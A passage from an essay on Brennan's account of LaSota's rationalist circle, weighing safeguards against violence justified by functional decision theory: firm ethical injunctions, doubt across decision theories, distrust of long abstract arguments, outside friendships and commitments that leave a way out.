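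Leverage Research and Black Lotus offer a rough comparison with LaSota's circle. Both had grand aims and were quite isolated, and Brennan describes serious abuse in both but links neither to any killings. LaSota's doctrine may explain the difference, or the guns and arrest warrants may, but three groups are too few to tell. Brennan's sources also disagree about whether the three belong together. One described a type of cult in which friends shut themselves in a house, take drugs and discuss the implications of some idea. This source thought LaSota's circle was something else, while Brennan was inclined to include it.

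The doctrine probably affected how some members behaved towards police, since they had argued for it for years and it directly prescribes how to act in confrontations. It is a poor explanation for the killings on its own. It seems more likely to have been dangerous in people who had few outside friends, faced serious charges and thought their opponents were evil. Private messages or testimony about what members were thinking at the time would be much better evidence than anything now public.

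One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Murder is common enough, but murders involving an elaborate philosophy get more attention, which could lead people to overestimate how often philosophy is the cause.

### Rules that no argument can override

Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are rules against doing something, such as murder, even if you have a very good argument for it. The reasoning is that people who are convinced by an argument for killing are nearly always wrong. If they were right once in 1,000 times, a firm rule against killing would prevent 999 wrongful killings for every justified one it ruled out.

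A committed consequentialist could answer that the one justified killing might save the world, which would outweigh the other 999. But the people who are mistaken often think they are saving the world too. Policy-based reasoning supports the rule. If your choice is linked to the choices of everyone who finds such an argument convincing, you should want all of them to hold back, because most are mistaken. Christiano similarly refuses to use complicated reasoning to justify harming people.

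A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to interpret the rule. Nearly everyone allows killing in self-defence, and a person who sees an arrest as an attack can tell herself that shooting an officer isn't murder. To stop her, the rule would have to be specific, such as never using a weapon against police who are trying to arrest you. Such a rule would save lives in an ordinary traffic stop, though it will sometimes be wrong, perhaps badly wrong under a murderous government.

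Brennan is reluctant to give up taking ideas seriously, which means working out what your beliefs imply and acting accordingly. Rationalists worried early about Covid and artificial intelligence because they did this while others deferred to experts. But wearing a mask or writing about AI doesn't require breaking a rule against violence, so a person can keep the rule and still act on most unusual ideas.

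### Doubt about the theory and the argument

Another safeguard is to spread one's belief over several decision theories. FDT is disputed enough to justify this. Schwarz published *On Functional Decision Theory* partly to explain why the theory has struggled to gain acceptance among academic philosophers. The LessWrong critic who blames FDT for deaths wants a theory that combines FDT with its two rivals, so that each covers the cases where another fails. The critic has not yet worked out such a theory.

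Dividing belief among decision theories doesn't always make people more cautious, because someone could apply the Evidentialist's Wager to resistance. Suppose you give a 10 per cent chance to a theory on which refusing to surrender saves 100 lives elsewhere, and a 90 per cent chance to one on which you lose your own life and save nobody. Multiplying the lives at stake by these probabilities gives 10 lives saved against 0.9 lost, so you would refuse and die because of a theory you think is probably false.

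A safer rule would be to harm someone only if every theory you take seriously recommends it. CDT would then rule out any act whose only benefit was to uphold a policy that had already failed. It would not rule out killing a witness to keep a friend out of prison, because that benefit is an ordinary causal effect of the killing. Doubt about decision theory can restrain people who would hurt others for acausal reasons, but it can't replace concern for the victims.

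Brennan also advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Even if each of ten steps is 90 per cent likely to be right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent.

The length of an argument isn't a reliable guide, though. A mathematical proof can have thousands of steps, and many rationalists came to fear AI through a long, abstract argument that concluded little else mattered. The case for never surrendering is short: if you give in, people will coerce you again. Checking whether an argument ends in violence would catch this one, though counting its steps would not.

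Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew some of LaSota's circle, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often end up relying on somebody else to think for them. Brennan therefore recommends checking surprising claims with someone you didn't meet through the group. Other suggestions are to keep several groups of friends, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to spend time on projects that can visibly fail. An outside friend can object to a plan to shoot someone without knowing any decision theory, but people who have disappeared from their friends' lives no longer hear such objections. Brennan asks friends of anyone drifting into such a group to stay in touch and talk about normal things, without attacking the group or making the person defend it.

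### Leaving a way out

LaSota wrote an early blog post against a way of binding oneself that she called self-blackmail. She had kept a file of commitments and believed that if she ever broke one, the file would permanently stop working, which gave her an extra reason to keep even small promises. She used the file to make herself work harder by giving herself orders in advance. After about half a year, she committed to too much on too tight a deadline, and the file stopped working. She came to think that people who bind themselves this way are practising being blackmailed.

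An essayist who had discussed the subject with LaSota in person agreed with much of her criticism. Someone who resolves at New Year to exercise twice a week doesn't know how busy or tired they will be in February. By then, they may refuse to consider whether the resolution was a mistake, because that would feel like weakness. The essayist still uses the method for light commitments, such as recording nicotine use without promising to cut down.

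For larger plans, the essayist suggests looking for things that are worth doing now only if you will follow through later. Buying home gym equipment, for example, makes sense for someone who will use it. Before buying, she should ask whether she really expects to exercise once she has it, and whether she would then be glad overall. If her circumstances change, she can stop, having lost some money, but a person who has sworn to die before surrendering has no such way out.

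Defenders of FDT can repeat their objection that a commitment you can back out of doesn't deter anybody. The LessWrong critic who blames FDT for deaths answered that people get hurt because they feel forced to carry out a commitment after it has become a bad idea. Both points seem right. Whether binding yourself is worthwhile depends on how well the other side can predict you and on what you lose if deterrence fails. A person might reasonably commit to losing $1,000 rather than giving in to a blackmailer, but refuse any commitment that could kill someone.

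A threatener who knew about that exception could exploit it by threatening her life instead of her money. But very few people who threaten to kill choose their victims by working out who has sworn never to give in.

LaSota's criticism of self-blackmail also shows why a warning against commitments might not have changed her mind. In the bear case, she wanted people to believe, in the moment, that standing still works, not to obey a promise made by an earlier self. Someone who believes that doesn't feel bound by anything and would see no need for a way out.

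As a remedy, the LessWrong critic proposes that people care about themselves enough that setting themselves up to die would feel cruel. This might have protected some of the people the critic describes, but it would not protect a landlord or a police officer, whose safety depends on how much the other person cares about them.
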